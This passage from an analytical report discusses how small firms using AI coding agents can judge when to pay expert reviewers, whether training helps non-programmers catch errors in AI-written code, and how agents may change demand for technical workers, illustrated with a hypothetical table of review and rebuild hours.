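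**Knowing when to call an expert.** This is hard because the owner has to recognise a risk without being able to assess it. If the firm pays for a review whenever the agent changes logins, payments, refunds or deletion, the owner does not have to judge whether a particular change looks dangerous. The owner also has to choose the expert. An analysis of nearly 50,000 freelancers on Upwork, described in UCLA Anderson Review, suggests that strong credentials may lose some of their advantage if AI makes freelancers' work more alike. An owner could then be tempted to hire the cheapest reviewer, although a review depends on the knowledge that separates an expert from a beginner with the same tools.

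Nobody has shown how much a short course would improve these skills in non-programmers. OpenAI ran training sessions for its staff in early 2026, and in departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of employees' AI output rose from about 20% to 75% within a month. These figures measure use, not whether employees caught more errors, and they come from a company whose employees know AI well and can use it without limits. People who also code without AI tend to check more often, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Fawzy and colleagues recommend teaching people to evaluate AI-written code as a skill separate from prompting.

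A useful trial would give owners an app with known faults, including some that never appear on the screen. Half the owners would first spend an afternoon learning to write down the results they expect and to test unusual cases, and the trial would count the faults each group found. If the trained owners found more wrong prices but no more refund commands that anyone could run, a small firm would know to train its owner to check prices and to pay a specialist to check who can issue refunds.

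### Will small firms need fewer technical workers?

The fall in freelance spending is some evidence that small firms will need fewer technical contractors because agents will do the work. There is much less evidence that they will need fewer technical employees, since few firms report cutting jobs because of AI, and a firm like the hire business has no programmer to cut. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* does find that firms that use AI in more of their functions are more likely to report a fall in employment. That could become important if small firms start to use AI more widely, but among firms with fewer than 20 employees, use was flat in the first months of 2026.

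A second view is that small firms will need technical people part-time, as reviewers. As a hypothetical example, suppose that in a town of 100 small firms, ten used to hire a developer to build an app, at 100 hours each. Agents then make software so cheap that 40 firms have an app built, including the original ten. Reviewing an app takes 15 hours, and one in five unreviewed apps fails so badly that a developer has to rebuild it.

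| What the firms do | Hours of review | Hours of building or rebuilding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten firms hire a developer | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 40 firms use agents and all buy a review | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| 40 firms use agents and ten buy a review | 150 | 600 | 750 |

In this example, technical workers have less work in both cases where firms use agents. But if 80 firms had apps built and all of them bought a review, the total would be 1,200 hours, more than before. The first two views can therefore both be right about an individual firm, which needs a reviewer for two days instead of a developer for two and a half weeks. Total demand in the town could still rise or fall.

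The last row shows that a rise in repair listings may instead mean that owners are not using part-time reviewers. Failed apps take so long to rebuild that technical workers have more work when most firms skip the review than when all 40 buy one. The platforms' figures fit this explanation at least as well as the hopeful one, and there is little sign so far that small firms routinely pay for reviews in advance.

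The third view is that agents give more people access to software without giving them the ability to judge it. Fawzy and colleagues call vibe coding "partially democratising" for this reason. They cite earlier research in which people without formal training often could not reliably find errors in AI-written code, even when explicitly warned that there might be some. This view has the most support of the three, although the evidence comes from individual users rather than firms.

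Access has widened less among small firms than the growth in users suggests, since most of the smallest firms still use no AI. Judging software also takes more than one skill. Most of the developers in Huang's study who mentioned business logic called agents unsuitable for it, but the hire firm's owner is an expert in the firm's own rules. An owner who writes down the weekend rule and checks it against old invoices can judge that part of the app as well as anyone could, but would still need an expert to check which users the app lets issue refunds.
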